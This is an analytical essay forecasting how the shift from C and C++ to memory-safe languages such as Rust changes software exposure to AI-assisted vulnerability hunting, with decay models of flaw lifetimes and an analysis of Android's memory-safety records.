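# Forecasting how the move to memory-safe languages changes exposure to AI vulnerability hunting

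## What is being forecast, and the terms it needs

For decades, companies and open-source projects wrote operating systems, browsers and network equipment software in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Memory errors have been the largest source of serious security flaws in these products. Many developers are now migrating to memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go, Java and Kotlin, which prevent most of these errors. They write new code in these languages, and some also rewrite old code. Meanwhile, AI systems have become good at finding flaws in existing code. To forecast the two trends together, forecasters have to estimate which systems attackers will still be able to break into, and through what kinds of flaws, while much old C and C++ code remains in use.

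### Memory-safety flaws

A memory-safety flaw is an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not. In *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the example of software that requests item 11 from a list of ten. If nothing blocks the request, the software reads whatever is stored next to the list, which could be something private such as a door code. If the flaw also allows writing, an attacker may be able to take control of the program by changing its data.

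Running past the end of a list in this way is a buffer overflow. The other common error, called a use-after-free, happens when a program gives back a piece of memory and then keeps using the old address, where something else may now be stored.

C and C++ permit both errors because neither language checks the length of a list, or whether memory is still in use, unless the programmer writes the check. Java, Go and Kotlin check every access to a list while the program runs. They also have a garbage collector, which reclaims memory only when nothing in the program still refers to it. These checks and the collector slow programs down. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) gives this slowdown as the reason operating-system kernels and network code usually stayed in languages without such protection. Rust needs no garbage collector because its compiler, the tool that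 turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use it after release.

The protection has gaps. Rust programmers can mark parts of a program as unsafe code, where the compiler cannot check every memory rule, and sometimes they have to, for instance to control hardware. In *Software Memory Safety* (2023), the US National Security Agency (NSA) still considers the marking useful because it shows reviewers where to look. Another gap is that programs in any of these languages can call older C libraries.

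### Logic bugs, and why a crash matters

A logic bug is a flaw in which a program breaks a rule its makers meant it to follow, without corrupting memory. For example, a payroll site has a logic bug if it skips a permission check and so shows every employee everyone else's salary. A memory-safe language does not prevent this, because the language has no rule about who may see a salary.

Testers confirm the two kinds of flaw in different ways. The classic automatic method is fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A program that strays outside its own memory often crashes, and developers can build in extra checks, known as sanitizers, that stop it at the first illegal access when it otherwise would not. A crash proves that an error exists, but not that an attacker could use it. Researchers call such an automatic sign of error an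 oracle. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (Böhme, Bodden and colleagues, 2024) gives the ready supply of oracles as one reason why people have mostly used general-purpose analysis tools to look for memory errors and injection flaws, in which a program treats hostile input as a command. According to the paper, OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in more than a thousand projects.

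A logic bug has no such general oracle. The tester must first know the rule that the bug breaks, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes these rules as implicit in how the software should work. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises Anthropic's trial on 21 known logic bugs. AI-assisted fuzzing rediscovered none of them before the researchers spelled out the rules, and one afterwards. Counts of found flaws therefore lean towards memory errors, which testers can confirm by the thousand.

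A latent flaw is one that nobody has found yet. Once somebody reports a flaw publicly, it usually receives an entry, called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. A flaw is a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a fix exists, and an n-day if they exploit it after the fix is public, against people who have not installed it. The catalogue covers only disclosed flaws, so a forecaster has to estimate the number of latent ones.

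### Where the 70% figure comes from

In February 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, told the BlueHat conference in Israel that memory errors had made up about 70% of the company's security problems over the previous 12 years. The news site Slashdot reported this as 70% of all Microsoft patches. That July, Microsoft described the figure more narrowly, as about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixes and assigns a CVE. The share had hardly moved in over a decade, despite training, code review and automated analysis.

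Other makers of large C and C++ products arrived at similar numbers. Chromium's *Memory safety* examines 912 high or critical severity bugs dating from 2015 onwards in Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those were uses of freed memory. CISA also cites an analysis of Mozilla's software in which 32 of 34 critical or high-severity bugs were memory errors, and an analysis by Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, in which 67% of the zero-days of 2021 were. By the time the NSA (2025) and CISA issued joint guidance on memory-safe languages, memory errors accounted for 66% to 75% of CVEs in major platforms, according to the trade magazine Professional Security.

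The figures are similar, but they count different things. Microsoft's covers everything with a CVE, Chromium's covers only serious bugs, Project Zero's covers only flaws that attackers had already used, and Mozilla's rests on 34 cases. "About 70%" is a sound historical estimate for large C and C++ products of that period. It is a poor starting value for a forecast because it is a share of the flaws that people found, with tools that worked best on memory errors. The share among latent flaws may have been lower all along. The figure also comes from companies with large security teams, so it may not hold for the software in a hospital pump.

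### AI vulnerability hunting in 2026

AI vulnerability hunting means using a large language model to look for security flaws in a program, usually in its source code. The model reads the code, identifies places where it may be wrong, and writes and runs tests to check them. Google's BigSleep does this daily on changes to V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities there from April to September 2026, against 37 for a specialised fuzzer. The work no longer requires an expert. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), the reporter Greg Otto, who had no coding experience, describes finding a real flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to roughly 50 organisations to give defenders a head start, a decision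 Bruce Schneier and David Lie discuss in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Attackers use AI as well. In May 2026 Google announced, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI.

### The four parts of exposure

The quantity to forecast is exposure, meaning the flaws that attackers could find and reach on systems in use before the owners install a fix. It depends on the number of latent flaws, the discovery rate, who finds the flaws first, and how long fixes take to reach users.

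Migration reduces latent flaws slowly, because a team that writes its new code in Rust adds few memory errors but leaves the old ones in place. *Memory safety*, part of Android's developer documentation, reports that over 70% of the platform's code is C, C++ or assembly and that a full rewrite is infeasible. Android's migration has mostly been limited to new code, and its record is the main evidence on how much that achieves.

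The discovery rate is the chance per year that somebody finds a given latent flaw. AI raises it, though probably not equally everywhere. Schneier and Lie argued that models do best on software resembling their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worst on industrial controls, medical devices and older embedded systems, unless the user brings expertise. That was an opinion about one model in April 2026, and stronger models have come out since. If they are right, obscurity still gives the less familiar systems some protection, but a single attacker with specialist knowledge can remove it.

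Whether a flaw is repaired or becomes a zero-day depends on who finds it first. A maker who scans thoroughly before release will leave attackers little to find only if different tools find the same flaws, and results so far suggest that they often don't. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo ran three leading models on the same three open-source projects, with the same instructions and checks, and got 121 distinct potential issues. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were each found by just one. Groß measured a 25% overlap between BigSleep and the fuzzer in Chrome's bug records, which tend to understate overlap, and about 60% in experiments designed to correct for this. Some of the variation is surely chance. Guidance published in October by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) warns that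 a single AI run will probably miss things that later runs would find, so repeated scanning should increase the overlap. It isn't yet clear by how much, and a forecast for well-defended software is sensitive to the answer.

A fix reaches users only after the maker writes and releases it and the owner installs it, and either step can stall. In May 2026 a Microsoft manager told colleagues that the Mythos model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them, according to a ProPublica story republished on Techdirt, and OpenSSF reports the same strain across many projects. Leaving a fix uninstalled has become more dangerous, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework that analyses security patches to generate exploits.

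### Why the usual measures disagree

Published figures on migration mostly measure the share of flaws that are memory errors, the number of memory errors, or vulnerability density, which is security flaws per million lines of code (MLOC). Any of these can improve while exposure gets worse.

A hypothetical product has 10 MLOC of C++. Over three years, its developers add 10 MLOC of Rust, which introduces 300 logic bugs and, through unsafe code, 10 memory-safety flaws. In the C++, fixes and new bugs cancel out. Over the same period, AI raises the discovery rate from 2% to 10% a year. Attackers are the first to find one in five of the discovered flaws, and the average user installs a fix after a tenth of a year. All numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

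| Illustration (invented numbers) | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Latent memory-safety flaws | 700 | 710 |
| Latent logic bugs | 300 | 600 |
| Memory-safety share of all latent flaws | 70% | 54% |
| Latent memory-safety flaws per MLOC | 70 | 35.5 |
| Memory-safety flaws found in a year | 14 | 71 |
| Found memory-safety flaws per MLOC in a year | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Memory-safety flaws that attackers find first in a year | about 3 | about 14 |
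| Memory-safety flaws with a public fix that the average user has yet to install, at any moment | about 1 | about 6 |

The makers could truthfully announce that the share has fallen and the true density has halved. But the number of memory-safety flaws has barely changed, and exposure to them has risen fivefold, entirely because of faster discovery. The density of found flaws has more than doubled even though the code has fewer flaws per line, so a density figure means little unless it is clear whether it counts found flaws or all flaws.

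The last row depends on the owner. The average user in the example has about six known, fixable flaws unpatched at any moment. An owner who takes a year to install each fix has about 57, and on a device that never receives updates the number keeps growing. The code and its flaws are the same in each case, so a forecast that covers only the software, and not the people who run it, would miss most of the difference.

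The memory-safety share can also rise while the software gets safer. If the developers had kept the original C++ and fixed flaws until 400 memory-safety flaws and 100 logic bugs remained, half of all the flaws would have been gone, but the memory-safety share would have risen from 70% to 80%.

Counting every flaw as equal is also a simplification. Kovacs (2026) reported in SecurityWeek that Google analyzed disclosures and found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on a distant machine. Where AI finds most of the flaws, a plain count may understate the harm.

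### The question

The forecast covers which kinds of system will remain most exposed to AI vulnerability hunting over one, three and five years from December 2026, and which class of flaw that exposure will come from.

The forecast horizon matters because the four parts change at different speeds. Within a year, the stock of old code hardly changes, so exposure depends almost entirely on discovery and patching. Over five years, migration can change the stock too. Systems differ more in how well they are maintained than in the language they use. A browser that updates itself within days and a factory controller that nobody has updated since installation may both be written largely in C++. The controller belongs to the long tail, the many C and C++ programs and devices that get little maintenance, scanning or updating. The forecaster needs separate estimates for memory-safety flaws and logic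 bugs, each given as a number of exposed flaws with a range.

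## Estimating how fast flaws disappear as code ages

A forecaster can estimate how many latent flaws remain in old C and C++ code from the flaws people have already found, as Google did in a 2024 post on its security blog. Google argued that memory-safety flaws still fall steeply when only new code is written in memory-safe languages, as is mostly the case in Android, because people keep finding and fixing flaws in the old code. The rate of decline depends mostly on the mean vulnerability lifetime, and published estimates of that lifetime differ by a factor of four between projects.

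### The decay formula

Google treats flaws like radioactive atoms and gives them a half-life. The density of latent flaws in code of a given age is:

D(t) = D₀ × e^(−t/λ)

Here t is the age of the code in years, and D(t) is the number of flaws per MLOC that remain at that age, including those that nobody will ever find. D₀ is the density in newly written code, λ (lambda) is the mean lifetime of a flaw in years, and e is the constant, about 2.718.

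The formula follows from the assumption that people remove every flaw at the same rate, 1/λ per year, however old or well hidden it is. A mean lifetime of 2.5 years gives a rate of 0.4 per year, or a 33% chance of removal within any one year. The half-life is the age at which half the flaws are gone. Setting e^(−t/λ) equal to ½ and solving for t gives t = λ × ln 2, or about 0.69 × λ.

Google estimates that five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 7.4 times lower than new code, based on vulnerability lifetimes seen in Android and Chromium, or 3.4 times lower, based on lifetimes from an academic study. If vulnerabilities decay exponentially, the first figure implies a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, since e^(5/2.5) is 7.4, and a half-life of 1.7 years. The second implies a mean of about 4.1 years, which is 5 divided by ln 3.4, and a half-life of 2.8 years. The gap between the two estimates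 widens with age. For ten-year-old code, the same formula gives a 55-fold reduction with the shorter lifetime and an 11-fold reduction with the longer one.

The formula also needs a starting density of flaws, and the simplest choice is to use the same one for every year's code. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) provides some evidence for this. GitHub ran its static analysis tool, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, on five years of changes to several thousand popular open-source projects. A line from 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as a line from 2016. However, the tool counts alerts, and many alerts are not real flaws.

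### Where the lifetimes come from

The academic study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), covers 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, each with at least 100 CVEs, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Chromium and the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers could link 5,914 of the projects' 11,959 CVEs to the change that fixed the flaw, and they obtained a lifetime for 5,436.

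The end of a flaw's lifetime is easy to date because developers record their fixes, but the start is harder. For each fix, the researchers found when someone had last changed the lines it removed and the lines next to those it added. They then averaged these dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines. They checked the method against 1,171 CVEs whose origin other people had already traced. It overstated the lifetime by 117 days on average, compared with a true mean of 1,248 days. Estimates for single flaws were often wrong by years, so the researchers only reported averages over at least 20 flaws.

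The mean lifetime across all the CVEs was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. An exponential curve fitted lifetimes up to about 5,000 days well, which covers 98% of the data. The mean lifetimes in the table are from the study, and the other columns are calculated from the formula.

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Half-life (years) | Reduction in density after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.4 | 11-fold |
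| Firefox | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.9-fold |
| All 11 projects' CVEs | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.4-fold |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.9-fold |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.0-fold |
| tcpdump (records network traffic) | 8.7 | 6.0 | 1.8-fold |

A forecaster who applies Google's 2.5-year flaw lifetime to a library like OpenSSL would expect 14% of the flaws to remain after five years, compared with 50% using OpenSSL's own flaw lifetime.

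Flaw lifetimes differed more between projects than between types of flaw. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between the lifetimes of memory errors and those of other flaws. For the period they studied, one lifetime per project is therefore enough for both memory-safety flaws and logic bugs. They expected modern fuzzing, which spread from about 2016, to shorten the lifetimes of memory errors in Linux, but they saw no such effect up to 2020.

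Lifetimes were also rising, by about 43 days a year across the whole dataset. The researchers favoured the explanation that the code as a whole was getting older while developers added new flaws at least as fast as before. Lifetimes could also have risen because developers were adding fewer new flaws, which left mostly old ones to find, but the researchers thought this unlikely because the distribution kept its exponential shape as lifetimes grew.

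### Google's simulation and a worked example

Google's simulation combines the decay formula with a growing codebase. Its inputs resemble Android and other Google projects. The code doubles every six years, flaws last 2.5 years on average, and new development moves to memory-safe languages over ten years along an S-shaped curve. By the last year the number of memory-safety flaws has dropped sharply, even though there is more C and C++ code than at the start. At that average lifetime, a third of the existing flaws disappear every year, so the total depends mostly on how much C and C++ the developers wrote in the last few years.

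Google says that Android's recorded flaws then fell even further than the simulation predicted, possibly because the company was also hardening the old code, so Android is an imperfect test of decay alone. The lifetime study can only have supported the decision not to rewrite the old code after the fact, because Android changed course around 2019 and the study appeared in 2022. Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here's why* (2024) instead describes the decision as based on the simulation, which was based on the study.

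In an illustrative example, a team writes 1 million lines of C++ a year for ten years. Each million lines starts with 1,000 memory-safety flaws, which have a mean lifetime of 2.5 years. At the end of the tenth year, the newest code still has all 1,000 of its flaws, the previous year's code has 670, the code from the year before that has 449, and the oldest has 27. About 2,980 flaws remain in total, 71% of them in code from the three newest years. The team then writes all new code in Rust (ignoring flaws in unsafe code). Five years later, each year's C++ has 7.4 times fewer flaws, and about 400 remain in total, although nobody has rewritten any of the old code.

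With a mean lifetime of 4.1 years, the same team has about 4,220 latent flaws when it stops writing C++ and 1,250 five years later. The final number differs by a factor of three between Google's two lifetimes. Doubling the starting density would double every count but not change the rate of decline.

### Flaws that never enter the data

A flaw's lifetime can be measured only if somebody has found the flaw. If no person or tool could find a certain kind of flaw, the mean measured lifetime would be the same whether the code contained ten such flaws or ten thousand.

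Suppose no existing method can find 40% of the flaws in the example above, and the rest have a mean lifetime of 2.5 years. The C++ then contains about 5,790 flaws after ten years and about 4,240 after fifteen. Researchers studying the project's CVEs would still measure a mean lifetime of 2.5 years and predict 400 flaws at year fifteen.

A short record is enough to cause this, even if every flaw can be found. In the previous section's invented example, the discovery rate started at 2% a year, which corresponds to a mean lifetime of about 50 years. If developers write code steadily for 15 years and people find flaws at that rate, the flaws found in that time will have an average lifetime of only 4.8 years, because none can be older than the project. That is close to the real study's 4.1 years. Yet 86% of all the flaws would still be in the code, while the formula with a 4.8-year lifetime would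 give about 30%.

Real records are cut short in this way. When Alexopoulos and colleagues assembled the traced CVEs for Linux, they left out flaws older than the kernel's current version history because nobody could date them. Their project averages may also reflect a cut-off. In an exponential distribution, the median is 69% of the mean. For all CVEs together it was 72%, but for single projects it ranged from 77% in Chromium to 102% in tcpdump. In the 15-year illustration it would be 86%. These ratios don't prove that long lifetimes are missing, but they make the good fit for the pooled data weaker evidence about any one project.

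The study's selection rule adds to the problem. A project needed 100 CVEs to be included, so all 11 had attracted plenty of attention from people looking for flaws, much more than the long tail of software projects has.

The researchers considered the objection that old code may look clean because nobody is searching it. They replied that vulnerability hunters probably don't treat old code and even older code very differently, and suggested repeating the measurement some years later. AI systems have since found decades-old flaws, which provides a kind of test the researchers did not have.

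Short flaw lifetimes can mean either that people remove flaws quickly or that the record covers only a short period. A better test is to check whether reports of flaws in a fixed body of code become rarer over the years, as they should if the supply of flaws is running out. Two papers from the 2000s report this test, with conflicting results.

### The dispute over whether software improves with age

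In *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos use the security researcher Dan Geer's distinction between sparse flaws, where each fix makes the software noticeably safer, and dense flaws, where one more fix hardly matters. They claim to settle whether flaws are sparse or dense with a C program that generates new flaws without limit. But a program built to produce flaws doesn't show how fast ordinary code loses them.

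Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) used public vulnerability records to track reports against four operating-system releases (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). None showed a statistically significant decline. The evidence is fairly strong for Windows NT 4.0, which had 111 flaws over almost seven years. If flaws had a mean lifetime of 4.1 years and effort was constant, reports would have fallen by more than half between the first and second halves of that period, but the fitted trend was slightly upward. The other three releases had between 39 and 106 flaws, and two had been out for only about three years, so a real decline could more easily have gone unnoticed.

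Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a release. Of the four groups, from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, he did get a downward curve, with a mean lifetime of 48.6 months (4.05 years), almost exactly what Alexopoulos and colleagues found 18 years later with far better data. The fitted curve implies a half-life of 2.8 years, though his paper gives 2.5 in one place and about 3.5 in another. Rescorla regarded the pooled estimate as the most favourable the data could support, and probably too favourable, because many of the programs were too new to have old flaws and because interest in a program tends to fade, which also reduces reports. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and that the benefit of finding and publishing flaws was unproven.

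Ozment and Schechter answered him in 2006 in *Milk or Wine*. They objected that his database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the code, and instead traced flaws through the source history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They found 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years and 15 releases, of which 87 were already present in the first release studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

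If effort was constant, a fall of that size implies a mean lifetime of about five years. However, exponential models did not fit the data. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one passed their tests. Its curve falls quickly at first and then flattens. Under that model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 40. Half of the older flaws that people found had taken at least 2.6 years to find.

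The two papers are compatible. Rescorla found no proof of decline in four mainstream systems, while Ozment and Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD, which has unusually careful maintainers. They chose OpenBSD partly because, if even its flaws were not running out, less careful projects could not be expected to do better. But the decline they found is harder to generalize to those projects than a lack of decline would have been.

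Later studies of Debian, a large collection of open-source software, had results closer to Rescorla's. *M-STAR* (2018) found that the rate of reported flaws was steady or rising, even in software that had been stable for many years. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020) also found no clear evidence that the rate was declining in widely used Debian software.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in Firefox. The density of known flaws fell over time in both, but newly written code was not consistently safer. Part of the fall is an artefact of the data ending in 2020, which left people only about a year to find flaws in a release from 2019. The researchers gave this warning about the most recent releases, but it probably applies to many earlier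 ones too, since half of the OpenBSD flaws took more than 477 days to fix and a tenth took over seven years.

The evidence for decay is therefore good where a capable team keeps searching the same code, and weak elsewhere.

### Edited code, copied code and changing effort

Even where flaws become rarer as code ages, the formula gives wrong answers if the forecaster gets the code's age wrong. Age is counted from when each line was written, and developers keep editing old files, so a 15-year-old file can contain a flaw from last month. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that a flaw takes at least four contributing changes on average, and that developers often make them during maintenance. One memory error entered the Linux kernel in 2015, disappeared about a year later in a routine clean-up, returned six months after that with a new feature, and was fixed within a month.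 Alexopoulos and colleagues count that as one long lifetime.

The date chosen as a flaw's start can change its measured lifetime more than any real difference between projects does. Shi and colleagues dated each flaw from the most recent change to any of the lines that the fix altered, and counted anything older than Firefox 4.0 as starting with that release in 2011. Their median lifetime for Firefox was 308 days, against 1,082 in the 2022 study. If these medians were used as half-lives, the number of flaws would fall 60-fold over five years with the first and threefold with the second. A forecaster should check how a study dated its flaws before using its lifetime, and should date the code line by line, not by the product's release year.

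Renaming and reformatting cause the opposite error, because they make old code look new. Ozment and Schechter found that two OpenBSD releases seemed to contain a lot of new code, mainly because developers had renamed and slightly altered many files. This lowered the apparent density of flaws in the new code. Density also varied widely between releases for other reasons, from 33 flaws found per million lines of code in one to 1.8 or none in others. The release with the highest density added security software, which may have drawn extra attention from flaw hunters.

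Code keeps its flaws when it is copied. Rescorla noted that NetBSD and FreeBSD shared flaws from a common ancestor, and that flaws in the original SSH remote-login program had survived audits by the team behind its successor, OpenSSH. If a product imports ten-year-old code, treating that code as new will probably overstate its flaws, provided the original was well searched and the importer took the latest version. Treating it as ten years old from then on is also risky, because fixes to the original reach the copy only if somebody transfers them. Each copy therefore needs its own removal rate from the date of import.

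The removal rate changes with effort. The Register (2006) reported on research that fitted an S-shaped curve to monthly counts of flaws, on the theory that few people search a new program for flaws because few know or use it. Reports can then rise for years while the number of remaining flaws falls. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software moved in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that the code had fewer flaws or that fewer people were working on them.

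New tools can also find more flaws in code that seemed to have none left. One researcher fuzzed the Linux kernel's USB code and reported a batch of flaws in 2017, then another in 2019 after resuming the work. A separate team later used a different technique to find more flaws in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. Two of the five longest-lived flaws that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined were in USB drivers, and each had lasted more than 13 years.

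High-severity flaws may disappear more slowly than the rest. In Rescorla's pooled data, they had a mean lifetime of 4.5 years, compared with 4.05 years for all flaws. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) cites an Android study in which more severe flaws also lived longer. The difference in Rescorla's data is small, but it doesn't support the assumption that people find dangerous flaws first.

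For a heavily searched C or C++ project, a forecaster can start with the project's measured flaw lifetime, or a range of 2 to 9 years if none has been measured, and then add an allowance for flaws that past methods could not find. For a device or program that hardly anyone has searched, even 9 years is probably too short, and the safer upper estimate is that it still has nearly all the flaws it shipped with. Faster discovery by AI will change the removal rate in both cases.

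## Measuring how many flaws remain in code written in memory-safe languages

Google's Android figures are the most detailed public record of how migration changes the number of memory-safety flaws. They also provide the most quoted estimate of how many remain in Rust code, 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw. The gap is real, but on cautious assumptions it could be closer to 50-fold than the 1,000-fold Google reports.

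### Android's yearly record

Google's *Memory safe languages in Android 13* (2022) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Partway through 2024, Google projected 36 for that year, and The Hacker News later reported fewer than 50. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 and 36% in 2022, and their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

The counts up to 2022 come from Android's security bulletins, which list the fixes in each update. They include only critical and high-severity flaws that Google's staff found or outsiders reported through its reward programme. Vander Stoep (2025), a Google engineer, published the 2025 share in *Rust in Android* about two months before the year ended. He expected it to change little because Google allows 90 days for patches. He describes his data as covering changes to the Android platform in C, C++, Java, Kotlin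 and Rust, including open-source code from outside Google, which would leave out the closed-source drivers that chip makers supply for phones.

The drop in memory errors explains only part of the fall in their share of Android's flaws. If the shares and counts cover the same flaws, the number of other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. Had it stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 55% of the flaws in 2022.

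Migration was probably not the only reason for the drop in memory errors. Over the same years Google increased its fuzzing, hardened the memory allocator (the component that hands out memory to programs) and ran error detectors on phones in use. Google argued, reasonably, that these measures could not explain the whole change, because other projects had adopted them without a major shift in their mix of flaws. But the speed of the fall suggests that they helped. Between 2019 and 2024 the count fell by 26% to 31% a year, depending on whether the 2024 figure is 50 or 36. That is close to the 33% a year that the decay formula gives for a mean lifetime of 2.5 years if developers add no new flaws, yet Android's developers were still writing a lot of C++. Rust made up about 21% of the new C, C++ and Rust code in Android 13, released in 2022, and in Google's own Android code, net additions of Rust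 did not overtake those of C++ until 2025. A company that copies the migration without the other measures would probably see a slower decline.

A plain count of flaws also understates what Android gained. In 2022 memory errors were 36% of the flaws in the bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. Over the preceding few years they also made up 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were confirmed to have used. Google attributes this to the versatility of memory errors, which can give an attacker everything the program can access, while a skipped permission check usually exposes one kind of information.

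The 2026 figures don't continue the series of memory-error counts, because they mix all classes of flaw and can include flaws in chip makers' components. Google fixed 25 Android flaws in October (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). The November total is close to the roughly 240 that the bulletins listed in all of 2022. If a fifth of November's flaws were memory errors (an assumption for illustration), that month would have had about 43, more than Google projected for all of 2024.

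The code cannot have become that much worse in a month, so the jump must come from faster discovery, from the way Google groups its fixes, or from both. A forecaster who extends the 2019–2025 trend in a straight line therefore assumes a discovery rate that may no longer hold.

### One flaw in five million lines

The yearly counts mostly cover flaws in old C and C++ code. To estimate how many flaws migration leaves in the new code, Vander Stoep divided the number of memory-safety flaws found in Android's Rust code by its length, about 5 million lines.

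He counted one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for decoding images. Google fixed it before it reached a public release and gave it a CVE to make sure the patch got priority. According to The Hacker News, the flaw had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and could have allowed remote code execution. Android's allocator, Scudo, would have prevented that because it surrounds large blocks of memory with off-limits areas, and a program that runs into one crashes before it can corrupt anything.

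Vander Stoep calls the estimate conservative because no such flaws had shipped. Google still issues CVEs for flaws that Scudo would block, since not every phone maker uses it. If Scudo becomes mandatory and Google stops issuing these CVEs, the count will fall without any improvement in the code.

One event is very little data, but it does limit how high the true density can plausibly be. If flaws turn up independently of one another, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of finding exactly k flaws is:

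P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The upper end of a 95% range is the value of m at which the chance of finding one flaw or none is 2.5%. Solving e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025 gives m = 5.57. The lower end is the value at which the chance of finding at least one flaw is 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−m) = 0.025 gives m = 0.025. Dividing both by 5 MLOC gives a range of 0.005 to 1.1 found flaws per MLOC.

At the upper end, the density in Rust is still about 900 times lower than 1,000 per MLOC. Leaving out the near miss would lower the upper end to about 0.7 per MLOC. The calculation accounts only for chance, though, and the two densities may not be comparable.

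### Is it a fair comparison?

Android's Rust is much younger than its C and C++, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The platform had about 1.5 million lines of Rust in December 2022 and about 5 million in November 2025. This estimate assumes that developers added the first 1.5 million evenly over 2021 and 2022, and the rest evenly after that. People would then have found about half of the flaws by November 2025 if flaws in Rust had a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, and about a fifth if the mean lifetime were nine years, which is at the long end of the range for C and C++ projects. The true density, including latent flaws, would be two to five times the found density, or 0.4 to 1 per million lines.

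This correction could be too large or too small. Some of the Rust code comes from open-source libraries that other people had already searched before Android adopted them. But researchers looking for memory errors have had good reason to search C++ first.

The C and C++ figure is also open to question. In 2022 Google reported more than one flaw per thousand lines, or 1,000 per MLOC, in "many" of Android's C and C++ components, including media, Bluetooth and NFC (short-range wireless). These components handle data from outside the phone, so attackers and researchers examine them especially closely. Google estimated at the time that Rust had probably prevented "hundreds" of vulnerabilities, but 1.5 million lines at that density would have contained 1,500. In 2025 Vander Stoep gave the same 1,000 as Android's historical figure for C and C++, without limiting it to certain components.

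A rough check suggests that 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of code (MLOC) is too high for Android as a whole. Android's documentation puts C, C++ and assembly at over 70% of the code. If the 5 million lines of Rust are part of the remaining 30%, Android has at least 11.7 million lines of C, C++ and assembly. At 1,000 per MLOC, people would have found about 11,700 memory-safety flaws in them. But if every year from Android's first release in 2008 to 2025 had produced as many as 2019, the total would be about 3,800, or roughly 300 per MLOC. The true figure could be higher, because some early years may have been worse than 2019 and the bulletin series leaves out less severe flaws. It would be lower if the codebase is larger. For a whole operating system, 300 seems a better starting value, while 1,000 remains reasonable for an image decoder or a Bluetooth stack.

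| Assumptions | Rust, memory-safety flaws per MLOC | C and C++, memory-safety flaws per MLOC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's figures | 0.2 found | 1,000 found | 5,000-fold |
| Upper end of the range for chance | 1.1 found | 1,000 found | 900-fold |
| Upper end, and four in five Rust flaws still latent | 5.4 in total | 1,000 found | 190-fold |
| As above, with the whole-platform estimate for C and C++ | 5.4 in total | 300 found | 55-fold |

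The last row combines every unfavourable assumption and leaves out latent flaws in C and C++, which would widen the gap if counted. Even so, a team that writes a new component in Rust avoids about 98% of the memory errors it would have introduced in C++.

Unsafe code makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines. If those lines had as many flaws as C and C++, at 300 per million lines, they would contain 60. Even if people had found only a fifth of these, we would expect 12 on record, and the chance of finding one or none would be less than one in 10,000. Unsafe Rust in Android therefore seems to be much safer than the same amount of C, provided that people have searched it about as hard.

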